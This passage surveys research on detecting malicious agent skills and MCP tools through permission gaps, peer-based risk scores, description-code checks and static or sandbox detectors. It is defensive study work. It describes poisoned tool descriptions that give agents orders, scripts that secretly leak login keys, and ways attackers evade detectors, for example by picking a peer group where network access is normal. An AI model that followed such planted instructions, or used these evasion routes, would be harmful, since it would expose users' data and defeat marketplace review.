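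The gap also depends on the method. Static analysis found evidence of shell access in half the skills, but the sandbox recorded shell use in only 518, or 8%. Counting only sandbox behavior in U will make many accurate lists look too long, because one session uses few of a skill's abilities, while counting everything that static analysis finds makes lists more likely to look too short.

Sandbox records can also overstate how much access a skill uses. In control runs without the skill, done for a small group of skills, the agent ran shell commands and read environment settings every time, evidently as part of its normal operation. This weakens one piece of the study's supporting evidence. Among the skills with a pre-approval list, 91 used at least one of the comparable kinds of access in the sandbox, and 54 of these (59%) used a kind that their list omitted. The static comparison found the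 same share, but some of the use recorded in the sandbox may have been the agent's own.

### Cloud functions and enforced permissions

Serverless functions are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their permissions are a useful comparison because they are enforced, as on Android, but are much more detailed. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy lists the actions each function may perform, such as reading from a particular database, and AWS refuses any others.

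*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source AWS applications with 1,293 functions. Its tool, PrivLess, finds the calls to AWS services in the code, works out which permissions they need, and compares these with the permissions the policy grants. It found unnecessary permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4. The medians were 9 and 1.

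The averages are far above the medians because some applications use wildcards, which are entries that grant a whole group of actions at once. The 184 applications with wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged about 15. The first group therefore held 98% of all the permissions in the study. A developer who writes a wildcard may not know how many actions it covers.

Sharing a policy between functions also gives them permissions they don't need. In one task-management application, five functions each needed a single permission but shared a policy that granted six. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could therefore also have deleted tasks.

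The researchers removed the extra permissions from several applications to check that those permissions were unnecessary. In a local imitation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. On AWS itself, 21 of 31 did, but nine of the other ten never ran because of deployment problems. The researchers traced one real failure to a call that PrivLess had missed.

PrivLess could not have found under-declaration. It assumes that each developer's policy is sufficient for the application to work, and discards any inferred permission that the policy does not grant. U \ D is therefore empty by construction. Drebin's definition of used permissions has the same effect, and Stowaway's published results concern only over-requests. The consistent finding that developers request too much thus comes partly from studies that looked only for that error. But enforcement gives a good reason to expect it anyway,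 as a comparison of the three systems shows:

| | A needed entry is missing | An unneeded entry is present | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android permissions | The call fails | The app can get access it doesn't need | 36% of apps over-request |
| AWS policies | AWS refuses the action | The function has access it doesn't need | 48% of applications over-request |
| Skills' pre-approval lists | The agent may ask the user first | The agent may skip a useful prompt | 59% of lists understate, 39% overstate |

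On Android and AWS, developers quickly discover a missing permission because something breaks, but nothing alerts them to an extra one. A skill's author may not notice either mistake.

### What would make the gap informative?

Under-declaration means little unless something other than the tool blocks whatever the declaration omits. With such a block, an undeclared use is either code that can't work or an attempt to get around the block, and both deserve a look. If the agent only asks the user about unlisted tools, an omission can just as easily mean the author was careful.

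The necessary change could be small. Anthropic describes a mode called "dontAsk", in which the agent denies any tool that wasn't approved in advance, so the list of approved tools works as a limit. Whoever runs the agent sets this list, which is separate from the one in a skill's header, but headers could work the same way. Skill authors would soon complete their lists, because an incomplete one would break the skill.

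Skill authors would probably then list too many tools, as Android and AWS developers do with permissions. Any author, including an attacker, could prevent every failure by listing all the tools. Extra entries therefore also need a penalty, such as a warning to the user or a slower review by the marketplace. Without one, a long list may only reflect convenience, and D \ U will be large for both honest and dishonest authors.

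The gap also depends on what a skill is able to declare. An analyser can't detect undeclared access to credentials if there is no way to declare it. Pandey and colleagues found four open proposals in the standard's repository for declaring credentials, environment settings, capabilities or required permissions. An entry can also be too broad. If a skill declares unrestricted shell access, that covers reading a file or contacting a website through the shell, so the gap disappears but the skill is no safer. The specification's example avoids this by naming git and jq instead of the whole shell.

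Finally, somebody has to maintain a reliable map from code to permissions, like the one Felt and colleagues built for Android 2.2. Agent tools are written in several languages and use thousands of online services, so a map for them would be harder to build and would need constant updating. Model-based scanners don't need an explicit map, but their judgements can change from one scan to the next. A marketplace that rejected skills over a gap would need to be able to show authors which line of code caused it.

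Even a perfect comparison of declared and used permissions would not flag a calculator app that declares network access and uses it. To question that access, a reviewer has to compare it with the app's purpose.

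## Is a permission unusual for what the tool says it does?

A reviewer can judge whether a calculator should have network access by looking at other calculators. If almost none of them go online, the access is worth questioning even if the calculator declares it. A program can make the same comparison for every item in a marketplace. It doesn't need labelled malware, only a large collection in which most items are harmless. Android researchers built several such detectors from 2012 onward, and others have since compared agent tools' descriptions with their code. These methods can help reviewers decide what to check first, but most of the mismatches they find probably come from careless authors, and a careful attacker can avoid creating one.

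### Rare critical permissions

In *Android permissions*, Sarma, Li and colleagues (2012) proposed weighing the risk of an app's permissions against their likely benefit. They estimated the benefit from the app's store category and the permissions of other apps in that category. If most apps in a category request a permission, it probably serves a purpose there.

Many rare permissions are harmless, so the researchers drew up a list of 26 critical ones, including those for sending texts and reading contacts. An app triggers a warning if it requests a critical permission that few apps request. A second version flags rare pairs of critical permissions. Drebin later outperformed the first version, known as the RCP detector.

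This kind of warning is either on or off. With a 2% cutoff, a permission that 1.9% of apps request would trigger it, but one that 2.1% request would not.

### A score instead of a warning

In *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012) replaced the warning with a risk score. They estimated how probable each app's set of permissions was, based on how often apps in general request each permission, and gave less probable sets higher scores.

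Their simplest model, naive Bayes, treats permissions as independent. Let θₘ be the share of apps that request permission m, and let xₘ be 1 if app x requests it and 0 otherwise. The probability of the app's permission set is a product with one factor per permission. The factor is θₘ if the app requests the permission and 1 − θₘ if it doesn't. The score is the negative logarithm of that product:

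risk(x) = −ln p(x) = −Σ [xₘ · ln θₘ + (1 − xₘ) · ln(1 − θₘ)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so requesting a permission instead of leaving it out changes the score by ln((1 − θₘ)/θₘ), whatever else the app requests. The score is therefore a weighted sum, like Drebin's, but its weights come from how common each permission is rather than from labelled malware.

Peng and colleagues wanted every extra permission to raise the score, so that developers could always lower it by removing one. This holds if fewer than half of all apps request each permission. Internet access was the only permission that at least half of apps requested, so they left it out.

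A second version of the model gives critical permissions more weight. For the nine that the researchers considered most dangerous, it behaves roughly as if they had added two apps that don't request the permission for every app in their data. This cuts the estimated share of apps that request the permission to about a third of its previous value, and adds about ln 3, or 1.1, to the score of an app that requests a rare one. Malware can lower its score by dropping rare permissions it doesn't need, but it can't easily drop the critical ones that its attack depends on.

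The researchers started with 157,856 apps from Google's store. Some developers had uploaded hundreds of nearly identical apps, which would have made those apps' permissions look normal. The researchers therefore merged apps with the same developer and permissions, leaving 71,331. They then scored held-out apps from this collection alongside 378 known malicious ones. With each of their models, a randomly chosen malicious app had a higher score than a randomly chosen store app more than 94% of the time. The rare-permission signals did clearly worse.

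The most complex model, which sorts apps into hidden groups, did slightly better than naive Bayes. However, it gave low risk scores to some apps with many permissions, so Peng and colleagues recommended naive Bayes with extra weight on critical permissions.

An app with a high score isn't necessarily malicious. The researchers describe an app that shows pictures of Justin Bieber whenever a text message arrives. It requested 17 permissions, many of them for its advertising libraries, and never used the one for intercepting outgoing calls. The researchers found nothing obviously malicious in its code, although some users would object to how much it could learn about them.

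The models also become outdated as apps' use of permissions changes. Nearly every common permission became more widely used between 2011 and 2012, and Peng and colleagues advised rebuilding the models periodically. Rebuilding them takes much less work than retraining Drebin because nobody has to label new malware.

### Text formatters and web search

The simple model compares each app with all the others, regardless of what the app is for. This can hide a mismatch between an app's purpose and its permissions, which a reviewer of agent tools would want to see.

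Suppose a marketplace has 200 skills that format text and 200 that search the web. These numbers are invented. Five of the text formatters have network access, and so do 150 of the web-search skills. The scores for this one permission are:

| | Text formatters | Web-search skills | All 400 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with network access | 2.5% | 75% | 38.75% |
| Score with access | 3.69 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
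| Score without access | 0.03 | 1.39 | 0.49 |

If the marketplace compares each skill with all 400, a text formatter and a web-search skill that both have network access each score 0.95. Comparing each skill only with its own kind raises the formatter's score to 3.69 and lowers the search skill's to 0.29.

The separate comparison can give a skill a higher score for lacking a permission. A web-search skill without network access scores 1.39, more than one with access, because three-quarters of its peers have it. Lacking access is unusual here but hardly dangerous, so a marketplace that wants to measure risk should count only the permissions a skill has that its peers usually lack.

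The independence assumption can also make a combination of permissions look rarer than it is. Suppose that ten of the 200 text formatters can run shell commands, and that these ten include all five that have network access. The probability of a formatter having both permissions is then 5 in 200, which should score 3.69. Naive Bayes multiplies 2.5% by 5%, which underestimates that probability by a factor of 20 and gives a score of 6.68.

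If no existing text formatter had network access, the first one with it would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. Peng and colleagues avoid this by adding, for each permission, one imaginary app that has it and one that doesn't. With 200 formatters, that gives a probability of 1 in 202 and a score of 5.3. With only eight, it gives 1 in 10 and a score of 2.3, so a newcomer's network access hardly stands out.

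All five formatters with network access get the same score, even if one uses that access to check for updates and another uses it to send every document to a stranger.

### Looking for a reason in the description

An app's store category is a crude guide to its purpose, and its description gives more detail. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) searches the description for a sentence explaining why the app needs a given permission. If there isn't one, the store could warn the user or ask the developer for a reason.

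Searching for keywords does this badly. "Contact me" followed by an email address has nothing to do with the phone's address book, while an offer to share exercises with friends by email may well require the address book without using the word "contacts". WHYPER therefore analyses each sentence's grammar to build a tree of actions and the things they affect. It compares the tree with a model of the permission that lists related actions and resources, such as sharing and contacts. Part of this model comes from Android's documentation.

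Pandita and colleagues tested WHYPER on nearly 10,000 sentences from the descriptions of 581 popular apps, for three permissions: reading the address book, reading the calendar and recording audio. On average, 82.8% of the sentences it picked out described a need for the permission, and it found 81.5% of all the sentences that described one. These figures measure how accurately it identifies such sentences, not how well it detects malware. The researchers expected it to work less well for technical permissions, such as checking the state of the network, which descriptions seldom mention.

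WHYPER doesn't examine an app's code. CHABADA, which Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) presented in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, does. It also compares each app with similar ones, as Sarma and colleagues did, but it forms the groups from the descriptions. A later paper by Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014) sets out the steps:

1. Collect a large number of apps that are presumably benign.
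2. Identify the topics in each app's description, such as weather or maps.
3. Group apps with similar topics.
4. Find the sensitive API calls that the apps in each group make.
5. Flag the apps whose calls are unusual for their group.

In a group of weather and travel apps, for instance, reading the user's location is normal, but sending text messages is not. Gorla and colleagues applied CHABADA to more than 22,500 apps. It flagged 56% of malware that was new to it, without using any known malware patterns. Some misses are to be expected, because the method can only catch malware that behaves differently from the other apps in its group.

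### Descriptions and code in MCP servers

An agent's model can't see an MCP tool's code, so it has to rely on the description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of these descriptions across 2,214 Python servers with 19,200 tools. About 11% of the tools had no description. Of the 17,030 tools with descriptions, the researchers' detector classed 1,907 (11%) as having descriptions inconsistent with the code. These tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

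The most common problem, in 35% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that promised more than the code could do. Side effects missing from the description, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, were the main problem in only about a quarter (roughly 470 tools, or 2.5% of the total).

Some of the examples look like copying errors. One tool offered weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Others are more serious:

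- A tool for trading on an exchange promised to ask the user before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately.
- A PDF converter that was supposed to work locally uploaded the user's file to an outside service.
- A tool that was meant only to repeat a message added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.

The detector, DCIChecker, first gathers the code behind each tool, including functions the tool calls indirectly, and lists the sensitive API calls. It then asks a language model whether the tool's description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two arguments and decide. On real tools, asking only the first question found just 47% of the inconsistencies. Asking only the second found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false.

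Shi and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a detection rate of 97% for the full method. The detection rate is too high for real use because they tested equal numbers of tools from two groups of very different sizes. They checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had classed as inconsistent and 200 that it had classed as consistent, and found eight errors in the first group and five in the second. But the full consistent group was about eight times as large as the inconsistent one. If DCIChecker was wrong about 2.5% of the 15,123 tools in the consistent group, it missed about 380 inconsistencies and correctly found about 1,830, for a detection rate of about 83%. This estimate is rough, since it depends on only five missed cases, but it also suggests that inconsistency is somewhat more common than the study reports.

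### Matching promises to behaviour in skills

The same comparison is harder for skills, because instructions in English can be part of the implementation. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "run the synchronization script and upload its result". This is an instruction to the agent, so it belongs with the code. A sample command in the same file might instead show users what the skill can do, which makes it part of the declaration.

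SkillConsist uses a language model to separate the two kinds of statement, and program analysis to add details from the code. It then links related statements, since one promise may correspond to several steps. Finally, it searches for matches in both directions. A promise without matching behaviour is unimplemented, behaviour without a matching promise is undeclared, and a contradictory pair is a conflict. It reports a promise or behaviour as unmatched only after it has finished searching the other side. When Meng and colleagues removed this requirement, false findings rose from 278 to 5,039.

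SkillConsist was tested on the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and 133 from Skill-Inject, a collection made to measure how vulnerable agents are to attacks through skill files. Human reviewers judged 319 of these 633 skills inconsistent. SkillConsist found 89% of them, and 87% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. Its F1 was 0.88, against about 0.68 for the best other method tested.

SkillConsist was much worse at showing what was wrong. Only 68% of its individual findings were valid, and they covered 58% of the inconsistencies that the reviewers had marked. In most of the missed cases, it had retrieved the relevant passages but failed to match them. It often reported undeclared behaviour falsely because it searched incompletely or didn't recognise two names for the same thing. A marketplace that sent these findings straight to authors would often ask them to fix the wrong line.

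### When a mismatch affects the result

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, tested whether inconsistencies matter when an agent uses a skill. They first confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, then built 49 tasks that each depended on one of them. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill, three times with a minimally repaired copy and three times without any skill. The score is the share of automatic checks that the agent's work passed:

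| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Repairing the skills helped Haiku considerably but barely helped DeepSeek. Even a flawed skill was better than none, so a marketplace that removed every inconsistent skill would make its users worse off.

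The models read the skill in 97% of the runs, so they differed in how they reacted to the flaw rather than in whether they saw it. In 30% of its runs, Haiku acted on the inconsistency and failed in a way that the repair would have prevented, compared with 12% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek more often triggered the faulty behaviour but still produced work that passed the relevant checks. The most harmful type of inconsistency was a promised behaviour that the code didn't implement, which accounted for 41 of the 97 preventable failures.

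These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the inconsistencies. They also mostly excluded cases where the code does more than the documentation describes, which they considered usually benign. Those cases are the most important for security. A model may detect that a promised feature is missing and work around it, but if a script secretly copies the user's login key, the key is leaked as soon as the agent runs the script, and the agent could still pass every check. The study is good evidence that counting inconsistencies is a poor way to predict failed tasks, but it provides little evidence about hidden malicious behaviour.

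### Is it only neglect?

The obvious objection to all these detectors is that many authors write poor documentation. The three studies of agent tools found inconsistencies almost everywhere they looked:

| Study | Collection | Share with an inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 2,214 MCP servers | 35% |
| Meng and colleagues | 500 popular ClawHub skills | 52% |
| Fan and colleagues | 488 skills from GitHub | 67% |

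The definitions differ, so the rows don't show that one collection is worse than another. Fan and colleagues, for example, also counted contradictions between two documents and outdated assumptions about the user's computer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found similar neglect in the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers. About 32% explained an input incorrectly and 29% didn't explain what a tool returns. They call the pattern "code-first, description-last". Part of the cause may be technical. Shi and colleagues explain that the standard Python software for MCP can use a programmer's notes in the code as the tool's description. A programmer who doesn't know this may publish a note meant for coworkers, or no description at all.

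Malicious skills are far rarer than inconsistent ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed that about 0.16% of the skills in their collection were malicious. Even if the true share on ClawHub were ten times as high and every malicious skill had an inconsistency, only about 3% of inconsistent skills would be malicious. This estimate assumes that the 52% inconsistency rate for popular skills holds for the whole marketplace.

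The objection is right about intent, but neglect can also do harm. A user whose agent places an order without asking loses the same money whether the tool's author lied or forgot to write the confirmation step. A marketplace can send such a tool back for correction without accusing its author of lying.

To find malicious skills, a detector has to consider what a mismatch allows the skill to do. Meng and colleagues asked a language model to grade the risk of each SkillConsist finding in the 133 Skill-Inject skills, 84 of which were malicious. An existing static check caught 42 of the 84, with one false alarm. Also flagging skills with medium-risk or high-risk findings raised the total to 53, with two false alarms. This is a useful gain, but the combined method still missed 31 malicious skills, and the test used a small collection built around attacks.

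### A description that fits the permissions

An attacker can also avoid the mismatch. Reviewers of the Skill-Inject collection found inconsistencies in only 60 of its 133 skills, so at least 24 of the 84 malicious skills were consistent. Inconsistencies were less common in this collection (45%) than among ClawHub's most popular skills (52%).

An accurate description may even help an attacker. When Wang and colleagues had models choose between servers that did the same job, the models picked the one with the well-written description 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. Attackers therefore have good reason to write their descriptions more carefully than honest developers do.

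Pandita and colleagues acknowledged that developers can lie and that WHYPER wouldn't detect it. They assumed that a human reading the description before installing the app would notice an odd claim. That safeguard is weaker for agents, because the reader is often a model looking for a tool that fits the task. If a text formatter's description says it sends documents to an online service for "quality checks", the description would match the code, and the model might still select the tool.

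Comparing tools with their peers is harder to defeat in this way, because the formatter would still be one of the few in its group that go online. But attackers can choose their peers, since CHABADA forms its groups from descriptions that developers write. An attacker who needs network access can publish a web-search skill, which lowers the score from 3.69 to 0.29 in the invented marketplace. The skill would have to search the web well enough to keep its users, but that is a small obstacle. Marketplaces should therefore not rely on these scores in groups where dangerous access is normal, such as skills that deploy software with a shell and the user's keys.

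## How well do static detectors work on agent tools?

Static detectors for agent tools often score very well on their developers' own test collections and much worse elsewhere. For example, a linear classifier similar to Drebin's caught 96% of the malicious skills from sources it hadn't trained on, but also flagged 62% of the benign ones. Detectors that examine a tool's code and permissions have mostly been tested on artificial attacks, and their weights or rules are set by hand.

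### A perfect score on tool descriptions

In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained a linear support vector classifier, the same kind of model as Drebin, on the words in MCP tool descriptions. Drebin records only whether a feature is present, but this classifier gives each word a TF-IDF score, which rises with how often the word occurs in the description and falls with how many other descriptions contain it. Common words like "the" therefore count for very little.

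The researchers had 1,440 descriptions, about a third of them malicious, and set aside a tenth for testing. They translated the rest into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and back into English, and the resulting paraphrases almost quadrupled the training set.

The classifier and two neural networks correctly labeled all 94 benign and 48 malicious test descriptions. Hand-written rules from a Cisco scanner caught only 10 of the malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged six benign ones.

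A perfect score on 48 attacks doesn't show that a classifier catches every attack, since one that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 48. The origin of the descriptions is a bigger problem. Every malicious one came from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions written for 45 real servers. The benign ones came from popular servers, including some run by Amazon and Microsoft. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score by learning to tell MCPTox's style from that of professional documentation. Drebin's features allowed a similar shortcut when all the benign apps came from Google Play and all the malware from Chinese stores. MCPTox also contains several attacks for each server, so closely related descriptions probably ended up in both the training and test data.

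Mattsson and colleagues examined which words most influenced BERT, one of the two neural networks. The strongest signs of an attack included "must", "should" and "will", while "get", "list" and "details" suggested a benign tool. "Delete" and "execute" were not among the top attack signs. The linear classifier was trained on the same descriptions, so it may well depend on similar words.

Such words are reasonable clues because poisoned descriptions contain orders for the agent. But legitimate descriptions often do too. A database tool's description might include an instruction that the agent must list the tables before running a query. A classifier trained mainly on MCPTox could learn to treat "must" as suspicious, and then flag careful documentation and miss an attack written as a plain statement of fact.

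The researchers acknowledge that the task may have been fairly trivial and that the detector would struggle with attacks unlike those in MCPTox. It was somewhat effective when they tried it on skills for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but they concluded that a good detector would need training data from skills. The detector never looks at a tool's code, so it can't catch a harmful script with an innocent description.

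### The same method on unfamiliar sources

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, tested what happens to this kind of classifier when the sources change. They merged 13 public collections, removed copies, and dropped 34 skills that had conflicting labels. This left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones. They then trained a linear SVM on TF-IDF values for the words in each skill's instructions and split the data in different ways:

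| Split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.93 |
| Malicious skills with similar structure kept together | 0.92 |
| Three whole sources held back for testing | 0.67 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding malicious skills and one for finding benign ones. Keeping similar malicious skills on the same side of the train-test split barely lowered macro-F1, so near-copies were not the main reason for the high score on the random split. Holding out whole sources for testing lowered it a lot.

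Nearly all the additional errors were false alarms. The classifier caught 802 of the 839 malicious skills from the held-back sources, but it also flagged 340 of the 545 benign ones (62%), compared with 9% on the random split. It had evidently learned what benign skills looked like in a few collections and flagged skills written in other styles.

An old Drebin model makes the opposite error and flags fewer apps as their features become unfamiliar. The training data may explain the difference. Most of Drebin's training apps were benign, whereas 77% of the skills in this benchmark are malicious, so a model may lean toward labelling a skill malicious when few of its features are familiar. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that balancing the two classes lowered the false-positive rate from 62% to 43%, which is still far too high for a marketplace.

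The exact rate says little about any particular marketplace, because one of the held-back collections supplied 293 of the 340 false alarms.

### A weighted sum of five scores

SkillsMetric is closer to Drebin in what it examines. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, describe a detector that reads a skill's instructions and scripts, scores them in five stages, and adds up the weighted scores:

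| Stage | What it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous commands and paths to credentials, relative to the skill's length | 0.15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Text that looks encoded or encrypted | 0.20 |
| Dataflow taint | Code that reads sensitive data, transforms it and sends it away | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Code that does things the skill doesn't declare | 0.10 |

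If p, a, d, i and m are the five stage scores, in the order of the table and each on a scale of 0 to 100, the total is

S = 0.15p + 0.20a + 0.30d + 0.15i + 0.10m + bonus.

The bonus is 5 points if two independent stages find something and 10 points if three or more do. Statistical anomaly doesn't count toward the bonus, because encoded text usually triggers pattern density as well. SkillsMetric flags a skill if its total is 25 points or more.

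Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand after looking at how well each stage separated benign from malicious skills. They considered their malicious collection too small to learn weights from without overfitting. They added the scores instead of multiplying them because many attacks trigger only one or two stages, and a single zero would have made the whole product zero.

Dataflow taint has the highest weight because complete chains are rare in benign code. Scripts ordinarily read login keys or upload files, but one that reads a key, encodes it and uploads the result is much harder to explain. This stage resembles the pair features discussed earlier, but it also checks that the same data passes through each step. It can add up to 30 points, making it the only stage that can take a skill past the threshold by itself.

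Capability mismatch can contribute at most 10 points. Chen and colleagues gave it the lowest weight because benign skills declare their capabilities too inconsistently for a mismatch to be a reliable signal. Pandey and colleagues similarly found that most pre-approval lists leave out something the skill can do.

### What SkillsMetric caught

The test collection had 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones. SkillsMetric's AUC was 0.93, which means that a randomly chosen malicious skill had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one. At the threshold of 25, the results were less impressive:

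| | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run over the whole collection | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 89.4% | 62.2% |

Cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn. In the single run, SkillsMetric caught 166 malicious skills and must have flagged about 96 benign ones. The cross-validated precision implies only about 20 false alarms for the same number of catches. Dividing the same skills into five parts should have made little difference, because nobody trained the weights and the threshold was fixed. The paper does not explain the gap, so the lower precision is safer to use.

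Detection rates varied widely among the 16 types of attack. These are some of them:

| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to the attacker | 28 | 93% |
| Hiding a payload inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Running an undisguised dangerous command | 29 | 83% |
| Installing a lasting backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Running an encoded payload | 29 | 45% |
| Giving the agent harmful instructions in English | 12 | 42% |
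| Downloading and running a script | 29 | 28% |
| Changing the system's settings | 9 | 22% |
| Destroying files or permissions | 11 | 0% |

SkillsMetric missed all 11 attacks of the last type, which Chen and colleagues call host destruction. These attacks use standard functions such as shutil.rmtree(), which deletes a folder and might also appear in a legitimate cleanup skill. The attack needs no network connection, encoded text or unusual library, and deletion commands are too common for the pattern stage to treat them as dangerous. To recognise the attack, a detector would have to determine which folder the skill deletes and whether the user wanted it deleted. With so few samples, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 24%.

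SkillsMetric did somewhat better on harmful instructions in English, but only because some of them included blocks of code. It detected 68% of all attacks through code and 35% of attacks on the host system, such as backdoors and file deletion.

Nearly all of these attacks were artificial. The researchers made 199 of the 266 samples by inserting harmful code or instructions into real benign skills, wrote 50 from scratch, and made 17 for particular attacks such as social engineering. This let them cover all 16 types at several levels of difficulty and be sure of the labels. They left testing on a broad collection of real malicious skills for later, and they admit that a determined attacker would disguise an attack better.

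The benign collection may also have made the task easier, because 1,600 of its 2,000 skills consisted only of an instruction file. The stages that scan for suspicious code therefore had much less to wrongly flag than they would have had in a collection full of working scripts.

Chen and colleagues also ran SkillsMetric on 138,133 public skills, at 142 per second. It flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. They checked the highest-scoring ones by hand, and most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and skills for testing a network's defences. Those tools need the commands and credential paths that the detector looks for.

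The scan covered only instruction files, because downloading all the scripts would have exceeded GitHub's request limits. Chen and colleagues believe that malicious code usually sits in the scripts, so the 1.75% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

### Inferred against declared capabilities

Another detector, SkillFortify, is built around comparing the permissions a skill declares with those it uses. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, defines eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, environment settings and the shell. A skill can have one of four levels of access to each: none, read, write or admin.

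SkillFortify infers the levels from the skill's contents. A web address implies at least read access to the network, and a request that uploads data implies write access. A shell command implies write access to the shell. If the skill declares its capabilities, SkillFortify compares the declared levels with the inferred ones and reports any resource where the inferred level is higher. A skill that declares read access to the network but contains an upload request would fail the check.

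Bhardwaj proves that, within the model, a skill can't exceed its declared capabilities if this check finds no violation. The proof covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts from the skill, not commands that a script builds while running. It also doesn't show that the skill is harmless, since malware can stay within its declared capabilities.

SkillFortify also has a list of dangerous patterns, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. In a test on 540 generated skills, it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones (93%) and raised no false alarms. All 250 matched the pattern list. A separate rule that looks for encoding combined with network access caught no others, and Bhardwaj reports that the formal analysis did not increase detection either. The test therefore provides no evidence that the gap between inferred and declared capabilities helps find malicious skills.

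The patterns and the test attacks drew on some of the same reported incidents, and the benign skills were generated to contain nothing malicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that benign skills from real installations would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on the three held-back sources of MaliciousSkillBench. SkillFortify flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the benign ones, so the skills it passed were more likely to be malicious than the skills it flagged, even though one of the three sources was SkillFortify's own benchmark. It received only the main instruction text in this test and might do better with complete packages.

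### Searching for the sentence that gives the orders

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) bases detection on the attention weights a language model computes when it processes text. These weights determine how much each part of the text influences the rest of the processing. The paper's premise is that a hidden instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it.

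The Locate-and-Judge detector splits a skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small language model reads the whole skill, and the detector ranks the pieces by how much attention the model gives them. It sends the top five to a larger model, which estimates how likely each one is to contain a malicious instruction. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the skill.

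In a laboratory test with 120 benign skills and 21 that contained inserted attacks, Locate-and-Judge raised no false alarms but caught only 11 attacks (52%). The small model ranked the malicious passage in the top five for 18 of the 21, so most misses occurred because the larger model classified the passage as harmless. Without the ranking step, the larger model caught 10. A difference of one skill is too small to show that ranking improved detection, but ranking did reduce the amount of text the larger model had to process.

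Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. They also had the larger model read every skill in full, which cost about $76. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills from these scans:

| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The reported precision of 83% (131 out of 158) excludes the disputed skills and the dual-use tools. Precision falls to 55% if the dual-use tools count as errors, and would fall to 36% if the disputed skills also turned out to be benign.

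Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, and reading every skill in full found 81. The difference was larger among the 82 skills that hid an attack behind a useful function: Locate-and-Judge found 68, and the full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues suggest that pages of harmless documentation distract the larger model. Nobody knows how many malicious skills both scans missed, so these figures aren't true detection rates.

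This study has the advantage of finding real malicious skills in live marketplaces, but it mainly tests the text in skills. Etteib and colleagues treat attacks through executable code as outside their main scope, and their detector has no features for permissions.

### Adding a sandbox and a language model

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis with sandbox execution and reasoning by language models. The static stage checks each skill for suspicious text and code using 58,674 rules. In the sandbox, an agent uses the skill for up to five minutes while the system records commands, network traffic and file changes. The agent refuses dangerous steps, but the system still records the skill's instructions to perform them. A group of language models then examines the skill and the evidence and reaches a verdict.

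The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They also gave the language models less evidence to see what each kind contributed:

| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill alone | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| The skill and static findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| The skill and sandbox records | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
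| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

Static findings greatly reduced false alarms, but they made the system miss nearly half of the attacks it would otherwise have caught. The language models may have treated a lack of serious findings as evidence of safety. But when the models already had the sandbox records, static findings helped them catch five more attacks without any new false alarms.

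The test probably favors the sandbox. Half of the malicious skills in the overall collection came from MalSkillBench, which kept a generated attack only if its harmful behavior had appeared in a sandbox. Attacks that stay inactive during a short run would therefore be underrepresented. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill only once, and they took 200 of their 300 benign skills from a public list without checking them.

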